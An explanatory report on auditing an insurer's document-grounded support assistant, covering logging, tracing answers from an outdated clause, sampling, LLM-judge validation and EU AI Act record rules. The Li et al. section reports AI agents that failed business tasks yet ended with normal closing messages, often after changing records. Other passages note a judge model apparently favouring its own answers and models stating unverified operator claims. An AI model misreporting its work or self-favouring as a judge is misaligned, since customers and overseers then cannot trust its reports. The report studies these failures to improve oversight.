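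*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, November 2026), a study of customer support, suggests that this problem is common. It examined 2,760 past replies by human operators to questions about a referral programme. A checking agent split the replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared them with the knowledge base and customer records available to the company's assistant. The agent verified 74.8% of the claims but could fully verify only 54.8% of the replies. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete.

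An unresolved claim isn't necessarily false, because an operator may have seen records that the assistant couldn't open. But an assistant that learns to imitate operators' replies may state similar facts without being able to check them. Stoianov and colleagues tested this by training a model with rewards for accuracy and for including operators' claims in its answers. An automated judge flagged hallucinations in 39.1% of the model's text answers when the second reward counted all of the operators' claims, and in 32.5% when it counted only verified ones. The model answered just as often when only verified claims counted, but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need fell from 72.6% to 68.3%.

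The company sorted the unresolved claims by whether the assistant lacked knowledge, customer data or clear service rules. Editors and developers then revised documents, gave the assistant access to more records or clarified how it should respond. In a randomised test, the final assistant closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for an older scripted bot. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%, which matters because a closed conversation may still leave the customer without an answer. The new assistant differed from the old bot in many ways, so the test doesn't show how much the better documents contributed.

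The insurer's editor can sort the claims in each reply similarly. A general rule belongs in the knowledge base once the editor has found the contract wording behind it. A fact about one customer stays in that customer's file, although the insurer might later let the assistant look up such facts securely. A one-off exception, such as waiving the 45-day limit after a cancelled flight, also stays out of the knowledge base unless the insurer wants to offer it to everyone. The employee who wrote the reply may not notice which parts came from the customer's file, so someone else should approve the new page.

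## Auditing the assistant and its records

Each week, 8,820 of the insurer's answers reach customers without review. The insurer can find out how many are wrong only by checking a sample afterwards, and what it can check depends on what the assistant recorded when it answered.

### What each kind of assistant leaves to audit

Suppose an auditor reviews an old answer: "You are not covered, because the limit is 30 days." If an ungrounded assistant wrote it, the record contains at most the question, the instructions, the model version and the answer. The auditor can check the customer's contract and find that the answer is wrong, but she can't tell where the 30-day figure came from or which other answers have the same fault.

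With a grounded assistant, she can also compare the answer with the passages the model received. If they give 45 days, the model misread them, and if they give 30, the knowledge base still contains an old wording. The comparison takes seconds, but only if the system saved the passages. Running the search again won't reliably recover them, because the documents or the search settings may have changed since.

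Asking the model again won't reliably recover a lost answer either. Mohammadi ran some tests at temperature zero, a setting that removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words and should make its answers repeatable. For one test case, nine out of ten runs agreed at first. When he repeated the test less than a week later, all three new runs contradicted the earlier result.

### What to record

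A useful log has one entry for every answer:

| What to record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Customer reference, time, question and earlier conversation | Find the customer and see what she was really asking |
| Search query and search settings | Tell whether the search failed |
| Each retrieved passage, with the document's name and version | Check support, and trace a bad document |
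| Full prompt and model version | See which instructions the model received |
| The answer as sent, with its citations | Judge what the customer read |
| Escalation decision, with the scores and threshold behind it | See why an answer went out without review |
| Reviewer's name, changes and time of approval | See what the human check added |

arc42's *Grounded customer support answer*, a sample quality requirement for software designers, has a similar list, but it asks for "retrieved source identifiers" instead of the passages themselves. That is enough only if the insurer keeps every old version of every document. The sample requirement also covers only the answers chosen for review. An insurer should log all of them, because a partial log can't identify everyone who received a particular answer. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, flags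 sampling-only logging as a fault. It also flags logs that don't link an answer to a version of the system.

The log should contain the prompt the model received, which may differ from the one the developers think they sent. Do Rosario and colleagues tested commercial assistants and discovered only afterwards, from their logs, that the instruction to decline had never reached their own company's product. Their logs were append-only, which means software can add entries but can't change old ones, so outsiders can recompute the results.

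Companies can easily overlook the reviewer's part of the record. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for recording what a language model receives and produces. Its developers could then trace errors that customers reported, but the log identified only the organisation using the software, not the person who had overseen a result. Identifying that person would have required changing the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

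A security standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, goes further by requiring logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time and the outcome, as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full record of inputs, outputs and versions is insufficient for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handoffs and weak oversight. To help detect weak oversight, the insurer could record whether a reviewer opened the cited clause before approving a draft. If someone approves 40 drafts in a row without opening a cited clause, the review has probably become a formality.

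### Finding everyone who received an answer from a bad document

Suppose an employee discovers on 1 June that the old policy wording, with its 30-day limit, is still in the knowledge base without a label. The 45-day wording replaced it for all policies that began on or after 1 March. With a complete log, the insurer can find the affected customers in five steps:

1. List every answer since 1 March whose prompt contained a passage from the old wording. The list should run until the wording stops appearing in prompts, since a removed file can stay in search results for a short time.
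2. Add later answers from the same conversations. The wrong limit remains in the chat history, and the model may repeat it after the passage has gone.
3. Remove customers whose policies began before 1 March, because the old limit is right for them.
4. Read the remaining answers and pick out those that relied on the old limit.
5. Contact the customers who received them, starting with anyone who had already suffered a loss and may have given up a valid claim.

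The assistant answers about 130,000 questions in those 13 weeks. Suppose the old wording appeared in 900 of the prompts and 400 of those came from customers with newer policies. Staff can read those 400 answers in 40 hours at six minutes each.

The first step must be a search by document version, because a model can use a passage without citing it. Searching the answers for "30 days" would miss "You were away too long to be covered" and would return correct answers about holiday homes, which do have a 30-day limit. An insurer with an ungrounded assistant has no better method than this text search, and it wouldn't know when the error began.

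Staff should also check the replies reviewers approved during those weeks and any page an editor wrote from the old wording. Otherwise the 30-day limit could return to the knowledge base in a page with a new title.

### Why escalated questions are the wrong sample

Escalated questions are convenient to audit because an employee has already worked out the right answer, but auditors learn little from them about the answers that looked safe, because the assistant escalated only questions that looked doubtful. An audit of escalations alone would miss all 80 uncovered questions that the insurer's detector failed to catch, and most answers that confidently repeat an outdated clause, because no employee reviewed them.

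Complaints won't fill the gap, since a customer who reads that she has no cover may believe it. Technical warnings are not much better. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked whether each agent had left the company's records in the right state. Across 12 models, 79,853 attempts failed, and in 85% of them the agent finished with a normal closing message. In 67%, it had also changed a record and its last tool had returned no explicit error. These agents were changing records rather than answering questions, but a wrong answer about cover would probably look just as normal in the insurer's log.

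### Sampling the unreviewed answers

The insurer therefore needs a random sample of the 8,820 answers. Suppose auditors check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − *r*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

So the true rate could still be about 1%, or 88 wrong answers a week. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation.

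The insurer's 80 missed questions make up 0.9% of the unreviewed answers, so a sample of 300 would include between two and three of them on average. About 6% of such samples would include none, and the insurer would then see a perfect score in a week with at least 80 wrong answers.

Smaller samples leave much more room for error. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) reports human audits of an assistant that answers citizens' questions. In one audit, the reviewers found no invented numbers in 40 answers, but by the paper's slightly stricter formula, the true rate could still be as high as 8.81%. At the insurer's volume, that would be 777 answers a week. Two of the 40 answers were wrong because the search had found a neighbouring procedure, and reviewers checking only for invented numbers would have passed them.

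Checking 300 answers at six minutes each takes 30 hours, a full week's work for one reviewer. If the insurer combines four weekly samples with no wrong answers, the total of 1,200 answers lowers the limit to 0.25%, or about 22 wrong answers a week. This works only if the assistant stayed the same throughout. If the log shows that the model version changed in week three, the samples from before the change can't be combined with the later ones.

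### Checking riskier answers more often

A random sample spends most of its time on easy questions. Suppose the insurer can identify 820 of the 8,820 answers as riskier, perhaps because they concern cover and the best passage had a low retrieval score. A random sample of 300 would include only about 28 of them. Auditors could instead take 100 from this group and 200 from the rest, with results like these:

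| Group | Answers sent | Checked | Found wrong | Answers each check represents | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 820 | 100 | 7 | 8.2 | 57 |
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 8,820 | 300 | 8 | | 97 |

The raw error rate is 8 out of 300, or 2.7%, which would suggest 235 wrong answers a week. That is far too high, because the auditors deliberately looked where errors were common. The correct estimate multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size:

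(7 ÷ 100) × 820 + (1 ÷ 200) × 8,000 ≈ 97

or 1.1% of the unreviewed answers. The single error in the ordinary group contributes 40 of the 97, so the total is still uncertain. One error in 200 is consistent with a true rate in that group of anything from nearly zero to 2.8%.

The method still helps considerably if the insurer has guessed right about where the errors are. If 60 of the 80 missed questions fall in the riskier group, the divided sample would find about eight of the 80 on average, three times as many as a random sample of the same size. It would also estimate the weekly total more precisely. A random sample would need about 560 answers to match it.

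If the errors were spread evenly, the same division would make the estimate less precise than one from an ordinary random sample. The insurer should therefore start with a few random samples and use them to learn which groups are risky. A targeted search like the one by Khairy and colleagues could speed this up. The failures it finds can suggest groups to check, but they can't go into the weighted estimate, because the search's questions did not come from customers.

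Every group should have some chance of selection, however safe it seems. An answer from an outdated clause can have a high retrieval score, a working citation and a confident tone, so it would end up in the ordinary group. Weekly canary questions are a useful addition, but they test only whether the assistant declines when it should.

### Checking the judge

An automatic judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, could grade all 8,820 answers every week. Before relying on the judge's verdicts, the insurer has to compare them with human verdicts.

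Simple agreement is a misleading measure. If 99% of the answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with a careful human 99% of the time and catches nothing. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The useless judge scores 0, and a judge that always matches the human scores 1.

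Mohammadi compared an automatic judge with his own blind marking on three samples of 30 question parts each. On the first sample, they agreed on 28 parts, with a kappa of 0.89. He then added a category for correct answers that included an unsupported extra claim. On the next sample, they agreed on only 18 parts, and kappa fell to 0.45. Five of the 12 disagreements were his own mistakes, three were claims the judge had missed, and four were borderline. On the third sample, with clearer rules, kappa was 0.52 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 0.61 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

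These samples are small and only one person marked them, but the pattern is believable. Mohammadi and the judge could both easily tell an answer from a refusal, but both had trouble deciding whether an answer slightly overstated its source. An insurer needs to make that distinction to catch "we may pay" turning into "we will pay". A good kappa on an easier marking scheme is no evidence that the judge can detect these slight overstatements.

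His choice of judge also affected whether one model looked better than the other. When the models were not told to stay within the reference material, Claude Haiku handled 54% of the parts properly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, according to the Haiku judge. For the same answers, the Sonnet judge's figures were 30% and 32%, which is no real difference. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, although Mohammadi suspects that it was mostly too lenient with both models. An insurer comparing two models should use at least two judges, preferably from developers whose models are not in the comparison.

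Some ready-made measures are unsuitable for this audit. RAGAS, a common tool for scoring whether documents support an answer, counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It marked down all 20 answers that Mohammadi tested, including five that he considered clean. If the insurer relied on this score, its assistant could appear to get worse as it learned to decline.

In larger comparisons, too, partial support is hard to judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 submissions to a public research competition. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch, and 72% when the judges edited existing labels. The second figure may be higher partly because judges left existing labels unchanged. Most disagreements concerned passages that supported only part of a sentence.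 Another person who re-marked the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Human labels are therefore not a perfect standard either, and the insurer should have two people mark at least some of the same answers.

A badly written marking scheme can do more damage than a weak judge. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency. The first marking scheme compared the assistant's answers with what the human operator had done. The assistant could propose fixes but not carry them out, so the judge penalised it for not acting and reported a hallucination rate of 60%. Someone checked 20 verdicts by hand, found the mistake and restarted the process. A person then reviewed the first 21 new verdicts and considered only about 76% of them sound. The judge had failed one answer that matched the real solution almost word for word.

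Using several judges doesn't remove the need to check the process. Do Rosario and colleagues used a panel of three, but one judge's votes were missing from 815 of 11,080 gradings because of a usage limit. When they added the missing votes, 12 grades changed, 10 of them in favour of their own company's product. Twelve changes are too few to matter much, and they had set the rule for filling in votes beforehand. A more serious fault turned up in trial runs, where the software that recognised refusals had failed silently. If this had not been fixed, they would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer.

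### Correcting a judge's error rate

If the insurer knows how often its judge makes mistakes, it can adjust the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula for the true share of right answers:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

where *p* is the share of answers that the judge passes, *q*₁ is the share of right answers that it passes, and *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The last two come from a sample that people have marked.

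Suppose the judge flags 6% of the 8,820 answers, or 529. It passes 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The formula gives

θ = (0.94 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.74 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 98.7%

so about 118 answers are wrong, not 529. Most of the flags are false alarms because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones.

However, this estimate is very sensitive to the share of right answers the judge passes. If the true share is 94%, the estimate drops to zero wrong answers, and at 96% it rises to 232. Staff would have to mark about 1,800 right answers by hand to measure that share to within one percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the marked sample is small. *AURA* (2026) offers a method that needs less marking. In one coding test, it used about 101 human-checked examples,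 compared with 590 for competing methods. It was tested on coding, maths and factual questions, so an insurer would have to test how well it judges whether documents support an answer.

A simpler approach is to treat the judge's verdicts as the risk groups. Auditors check 150 flagged answers and 150 that passed, then weight the results as before. The estimate relies on the auditors' verdicts, so a poor judge makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

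### The audit of 19,390 messages

Li and colleagues ran a large automatic audit that people then checked. In their tests of business agents, a language model played the customer, and the audit looked for invented facts in the customer's messages, not in the assistants' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each labelled 19,390 messages and debated the ones on which they disagreed. They labelled 1,227 messages (6.3%) as ungrounded. People did not confirm or replace the labels counted in this published total.

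Two reviewers checked a separate sample of 60 flagged messages and 60 that had passed, without seeing the labels. They confirmed all 60 passes. One reviewer confirmed 32 of the flags and the other confirmed 30, so roughly half were false alarms.

Weighting these results by group size suggests that confirmed flags make up about 3% of all messages. All 60 of the passed messages checked were clean, but a sample that small still allows for an error rate of up to 6% among the 18,106 messages that passed. The true overall rate could therefore be from about 3% to 9%. Judges like these can narrow down what people have to read, but 6.3% is not a reliable error rate.

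Under the marking rules, a message counted as grounded if its claim had appeared earlier in the conversation, so an invented claim could pass when the assistant repeated it. The insurer's judge should compare each answer with the documents and the customer's file, not with the assistant's earlier replies.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on these records, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems and have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

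The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses. The annex also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An assistant that only answers questions about home insurance would probably fall outside it, but one that helped screen job applicants would be covered.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the detailed minimum for logs, which includes the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified a result, applies only to remote biometric identification systems under point 1(a) of Annex III. A company that logs only the legal minimum could therefore still be unable to trace a bad document.

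The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents required by financial services law.

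Six months may be too short a time for an insurer to keep its logs. A customer who wrongly reads in January that she has no cover might not discover the mistake until autumn. But the logs contain personal data, and data protection law limits how long a company can keep it. A sensible retention period would reflect how long a customer has to claim or complain.

*Agentic process evidence* points out that keeping logs does not satisfy the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what triggers an intervention and where a case goes next. The insurer's escalation rules and log would supply most of this information.

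FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, suggests in *GenAI* that monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people review outputs. Jarvis (2025), in *FINRA Flags GenAI Risks In Annual Oversight Report*, quotes FINRA as saying that firms "may want to consider" company-wide supervision of generative AI, which is advice, not a new duty.

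EU law goes further when a company sells financial services online or by phone. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, a consumer dealing with a chatbot can request human intervention to better understand how the contract would affect her finances, according to a European Parliament summary. The rules have applied since 19 June 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023). MHC's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the Irish version as a right to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when buying. An insurer should check how the directive interacts with the separate EU rules on selling insurance. Because the right concerns purchases, the customer with the burst pipe, who already has her policy, would probably have to rely on the insurer's own escalation rules to reach a person.
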